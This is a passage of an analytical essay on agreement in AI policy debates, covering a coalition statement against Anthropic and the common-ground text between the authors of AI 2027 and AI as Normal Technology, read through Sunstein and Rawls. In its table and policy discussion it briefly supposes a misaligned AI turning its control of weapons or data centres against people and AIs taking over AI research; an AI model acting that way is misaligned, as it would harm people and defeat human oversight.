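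The closing words about "the greater good" seem to reflect a theory that many signers may not share. In September, Hendrycks (2026) had argued in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. A signer who thought only that Anthropic was hypocritical also put their name to a hint about the company's philosophy.

### Who organised it and who signed

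Hendrycks therefore had a public position to defend before the statement appeared, as well as a charity that needed donations. Some signers had commercial stakes. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and runs another company, River AI. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which benefits when developers share models openly instead of selling access to them the way Anthropic does. Leaders of campaign groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI also signed. Their jobs depend on public concern about AI, but many presumably took those jobs because they were already worried.

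The three signatories who won the Fields Medal, a leading mathematics prize, have no obvious stake. They also have no special knowledge of Anthropic's lobbying, so their signatures add more prestige than evidence.

Readers could easily have missed how central the Center for AI Safety was to the statement. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the charity announced that it had "joined a rare coalition" in signing. Six days later, it wrote in its newsletter that it had led the statement, and the statement's website lists the charity's own contact addresses.

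People who disagree with a joint statement don't sign it, so agreement among the signers is unsurprising, and even a thousand names don't show how many people declined. The range of opinions among the signers is more informative, but separate assessments from each of them would be better evidence, because an organiser who wants a broad coalition can choose wording that each faction interprets differently.

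### Two forecasts and eleven points of agreement

The second text began at a July 2025 workshop between people with opposing views of AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published that April, describes a scenario in which AIs take over AI research and soon far surpass people. *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. People from both sides spent two days at the workshop trying to find near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find almost none.

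Nicholas Carlini, who had also attended, drafted a list of what they agreed on. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, edited it with Narayanan and Kapoor until they were all satisfied. The magazine Asterisk published the result as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

They still disagreed about the longer term. The three scenario writers gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that people would outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

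The gap has not closed since. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo now expects superintelligence in 2027. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defended the view that AI is a normal technology, barring a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement.

Even so, both sides support research on alignment, along with safeguards that would work if alignment failed. They want developers to disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and they want stronger protection for whistleblowers. They think governments should gain the expertise to follow AI and should watch for companies secretly automating their own research. They oppose giving current AIs autonomous control of critical systems, but generally welcome the spread of AI through the economy.

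Two of these policies follow from each side's premises by different routes.

| Policy | If AI soon surpasses people | If AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Don't let current AIs run critical systems on their own | A misaligned AI could use its control of weapons or data centres against people | AIs may still fail unpredictably at simple tasks, such as booking a flight |
| Require audits and safety reports | Dangerous abilities could appear inside a company before anyone outside knew | Institutions can't respond to unforeseen harms that they don't hear about |

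The first policy is an easy case, because unreliability and hostility are both good reasons to keep an AI away from nuclear weapons. The second is less straightforward, because both sides want auditors to test systems during training as well as at the end of it. That follows from the fear of a sudden jump inside a company. But in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which seems to make audits after release more important.

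Their own doubts may be the missing reason. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does start to improve itself. Someone who is 90% sure that AI is a normal technology can still want an early warning in case it isn't.

### Where the agreement ends

The five writers say they disagree about strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think that controls other than alignment will help manage the effects of AI. The other three agree about weaker systems but expect those controls to fail as AIs become increasingly superhuman.

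The later *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Lifland and Kokotajlo, recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor's premises don't support such a delay. They say that people need not worry so much about how fast AI's abilities grow, even if it improves itself, because society can act when companies deploy it. Unlike audits, the delay would require a minister considering it to decide which side is right.

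The two sides must be arguing about probabilities, because they agree on an important conditional claim. Narayanan and Kapoor have strong reason to resist the claim, but they accept that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, the world will not be normal at all. The minister had to ask somebody to check what would follow if the other economist's forecast were right, but here each side has done some of that work itself.

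Openness about disagreement is also some evidence against a hidden motive. Two advisers who wanted the same law would gain nothing by announcing that their reasons conflict. These authors added notes on their differences to most of the eleven points, so a reader can see how much each agreement covers.

### What a joint draft leaves out

Drafting can also make two sides look closer than they are, because the final statement omits any point that either side rejects. Suppose a mediator suggests 40 policies, and each side accepts half of them for unrelated reasons. On average, both will accept the same ten. Those ten would make an impressive list of common ground, even though the two sides agreed no more often than they would by chance. A list of the rejected points would help readers distinguish real agreement from coincidence.

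Authors can also keep a point in a joint statement by weakening it. The claim that "governments should be on the lookout" for a secret intelligence explosion is hard to oppose, but it doesn't specify what a government should do if it finds one. The common-ground text is much more specific about audits, so legislators could learn more from that point.

The conversation Patel hosted in November 2026 is similar. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, put it at about 20%. Patel reports that they agreed on much more than he had expected, including that either figure is high enough to require a serious plan. They also agreed that America should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence go well will need a global treaty, though this doesn't show whether either of them wants one.

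### Agreement without shared reasons

People often have to make decisions together before they can agree on the reasons. In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreements" for cases where people accept an outcome without agreeing on the theory behind it. Judges can decide a case without sharing a philosophy of law, and people can protect an endangered species out of duty to the animals or in the hope of finding new medicines. Sunstein thought such agreements let people with deep differences live together and show each other respect, although an outcome everybody accepts may still be unjust.

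Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. For example, the drafters of a constitution can agree to protect free speech even if they would disagree about whether particular speeches should be protected. The common-ground text mostly contains fairly definite policies supported by people with competing theories. The condemnation of Anthropic is closer to agreement on a general principle, because its signers agree that an AI company should be safe and honest, but probably not on what a safe company would do.

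The philosopher John Rawls used "overlapping consensus" for a more demanding kind of agreement. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he described citizens with different religions and moral philosophies who support the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. He contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only while neither side is strong enough to break it.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, could be a small-scale overlapping consensus. Its supporters include trade unions, Christian groups and AI safety campaigners. A union might support human control to protect workers, and a church because of its beliefs about human dignity. Neither has to be wrong about the facts, and neither would have to change its mind if the other became more powerful.

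The coalition against Anthropic might not pass Rawls's test. If another company overtook Anthropic to lead the race, Soares would have the same reason to object to the new leader, but signers whose businesses compete with Anthropic might not, especially if one of those businesses were the new leader.

Sunstein and Rawls explain why people may legitimately act together without shared reasons, but legitimacy doesn't make their conclusion more likely to be true. Both were mainly concerned with disagreements about values and principles, which people may never resolve. The speed of AI progress, however, is a question of fact, and at least one side in the common-ground text is wrong about it. The two sides said there that they were working together on ways to measure which future was coming.
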